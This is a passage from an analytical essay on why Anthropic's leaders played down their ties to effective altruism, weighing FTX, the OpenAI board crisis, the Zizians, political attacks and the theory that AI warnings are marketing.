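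People can also have an innocent reason to avoid the label. In "Keep Your Identity Small", a 2009 essay popular among Rationalists, the investor Paul Graham argued that people think badly about anything that has become part of their identity. Someone who declines to be called an effective altruist for that reason is following the movement's advice. But that does not justify Karnofsky's wife implying that she knows little about effective altruism.

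### How the label became a liability

Anthropic's strongest motive for distancing itself from effective altruism is FTX. A jury convicted the exchange's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud in November 2023. His charitable fund had promised grants to many organisations close to the movement. Transformer notes that those counting on the money suffered when FTX collapsed, and that some grants were clawed back. FTX had also been Anthropic's largest early investor. Any article about Anthropic and effective altruism was therefore likely to mention a convicted fraudster, which a company that needs banks and hospitals to trust it would want to avoid.

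The crisis at OpenAI in November 2023 made the label unpopular inside the industry too, because many people blamed the effective altruists on the board for Altman's dismissal, though the evidence for that is weak. Reuters reported that the directors had approached Dario Amodei about replacing Altman and merging OpenAI with Anthropic, and that he had declined. Customers who blamed effective altruism for the crisis might reasonably have wondered whether Anthropic's board could dismiss its chief executive too.

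The Zizians, a small and violent group on the fringe of the movement, harmed the Rationalists' reputation more than effective altruism's. The group formed around Ziz LaSota, a blogger who had moved in Rationalist circles before turning against them. The Associated Press reported that police arrested LaSota and others in 2019 during a protest at a CFAR event. *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) links the group to six deaths and reports that LaSota will defend herself against federal gun charges. In June 2026, Pennsylvania prosecutors charged another member, Michelle Zajko, with murdering her parents. *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (Ramer, 2026) reports that the district attorney does not believe Zajko acted alone. None of these accusations had led to a conviction when the reports appeared.

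Cathell (2026), in *Meet the AI doomsday death cult connected to a cross-country killing spree*, writes that the group's single mission was to stop AI. The victims do not fit that very well. They included Zajko's parents, a California landlord and a US Border Patrol agent, and none of the dead worked for an AI company. But a headline like Cathell's may be all that many readers know about the Rationalists. The landlord and the agent died in January 2025, two months before the *WIRED* article, so the killings could have made Anthropic's staff more cautious. They still do not explain the remarks to Levy well, because those remarks were about effective altruism, not the Rationalists.

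Politics was another reason to drop the effective altruism label. TechRepublic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Distances Company From Trump Administration* reports that David Sacks considered Anthropic "doomers". Sacks also accused the company of planning to "backdoor Woke AI" and other regulations through states such as California, according to 404 Media. In February 2026 President Trump ordered the federal government to stop using Anthropic's software. TIME (2026) quotes a leaked memo in which Dario Amodei blamed the company's troubles on its support for regulation and its failure to donate to Trump or praise him. A Pentagon official called this a "total fabrication". Neither man mentioned effective altruism in the remarks *TIME* quotes, so dropping the label would probably not have protected Anthropic. Most of these attacks also came after the *WIRED* interview.

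Peter Thiel's turn against Yudkowsky shows how much the political mood had changed. Thiel had been one of the Singularity Institute's main donors and had supported Yudkowsky when Yudkowsky wanted to build superintelligence. He turned against him after Yudkowsky decided that nobody should build it. In a speech at the Oxford Union in 2023, Thiel complained that people who had once been excited about the future now wanted to stop it. In private lectures in San Francisco in 2025, according to *The Washington Post*, he said that the Antichrist of this century would be an enemy of science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky. Thiel fears that people frightened of catastrophe will accept a world government.

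Critics on the left and the right now use the movement's history against the labs. Duncan (2026) argues in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* that this history matters because people who came out of the movement are asking the public to trust them on AI. Orlowski (2026) writes in *The cult that wants to give human rights to robots* that effective altruism's influence on AI had been "kept well hidden" until *The Wall Street Journal* profiled Askell that February.

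### Hidden labels and the branding theory

Anthropic's leaders played down the connection when journalists asked about it, but "hidden" is too strong a word. Anyone could read the list of Giving What We Can pledge signatories, the names of Anthropic's trustees and a co-founder's blog post about becoming an effective altruist. Levy's article itself mentioned Karnofsky and MacAskill.

The charge also applies mainly to Anthropic. In 2023 Altman publicly credited Yudkowsky with helping to bring about OpenAI, even if Altman was partly teasing him. Hassabis never belonged to the movement, and Musk told millions of followers that he agreed with MacAskill.

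Dario Amodei formed his ties to effective altruism years before he had anything to sell, and by 2025 they were doing some harm to Anthropic's reputation. A company that had invented its fear of AI to sell the technology would have had no such ties to play down. People who think the warnings are marketing can still explain the distancing, since a company that profits from sounding powerful might keep the frightening forecasts and drop the embarrassing ties. The *WIRED* remarks do show that Anthropic's leaders adjust what they say about themselves to suit an audience, which is a good reason to give more weight to records from before the company existed.
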